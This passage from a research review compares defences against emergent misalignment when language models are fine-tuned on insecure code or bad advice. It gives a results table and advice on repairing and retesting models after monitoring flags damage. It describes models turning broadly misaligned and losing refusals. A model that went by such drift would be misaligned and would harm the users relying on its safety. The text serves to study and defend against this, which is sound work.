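Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared inoculation with four other defences. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. One defence penalises changes in the model's output probabilities (KL divergence), and another penalises changes in its activations. A third adds the "evil" persona vector to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the same shift. The fourth mixes in ordinary helpful examples, equal to 5% of the data.

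They chose these examples either at random or by a score. If $\ell_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on an example and $\ell_{\text{al}}$ is the aligned model's loss, the score is

$$s=\frac{\ell_{\text{mis}}-\ell_{\text{al}}}{\ell_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that a misaligned model would find the answer much less natural than an aligned one. They also removed refusals, because too many of them made the models' answers incoherent.

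The table's first three columns are averages over the four harmful datasets. The other two show how well a model learned arithmetic with swapped operator meanings and how well it learned school mathematics through reinforcement learning.

| Defence | Misaligned in general, 7B | Misaligned in general, 32B | Bad answers on the trained subject, 32B | Swapped arithmetic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
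| None | 18.8% | 30.3% | 44.4% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | not reported | not reported | 34.0% | not reported |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 18.7% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Evil vector | 0.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 4.5% | 31.7% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| Random examples | 2.2% | 5.2% | 41.2% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected examples | 1.0% | 4.5% | 40.7% | 35.7% | not reported |

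The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, because it penalised changes on the prompts where the answers had to change. This may be an extreme case, since the penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese. The evil vector was the most effective defence in supervised fine-tuning, but with reinforcement learning the model's mathematics score fell from 66.3% before training to 38.3% after it.

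Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected examples. These are a reasonable default, but their advantage over random ones was small in the larger model, and most scores come from single runs. Their ranking also penalises a defence if it stops the model from giving bad answers on the trained subject, because Kaczér and colleagues want customers to be able to teach unusual behaviour. A company that included bad medical advice by mistake would prefer the defences that block it.

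Inoculation worked much better in the larger model, possibly because that model follows an instruction to be evil more fully, which would leave less for it to learn from the training data.

The activation penalty failed, and penalties on changes in the weights have also performed poorly. Kim and colleagues found that such a penalty barely reduced unsafe answers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that it protected old facts much less than a penalty on output probabilities did.

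### After an alarm

If monitoring detects damage during fine-tuning, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but this helps only if the model learned the task before the damage occurred. Otherwise, the developer can either train the model again or repair it.

For a new run, developers should choose a remedy based on what they want to preserve. There is good evidence that replay and FINCH help preserve knowledge and skills, and that safety examples and gentler training settings help preserve refusals. If the concern is general misalignment, developers should first look for the harmful data and remove it. Ordinary helpful examples are then the easiest thing to add.

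Repair is easier when the old behaviour has survived fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a method that makes harmful answers less likely while preserving performance on the new task. Its premise is that fine-tuning leaves the shape of the loss on harmful content intact and shifts safe behaviour without erasing it. This premise fits Guo and colleagues' success in restoring refusals with ten examples, but it is harder to reconcile with their finding that curvature rose sharply in the last layer.

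A repaired model needs a harder test than the one used to find the problem. The retest should include prompts in the format of the original fine-tuning data, because Dubiński and colleagues' models still misbehaved on such prompts after repair.
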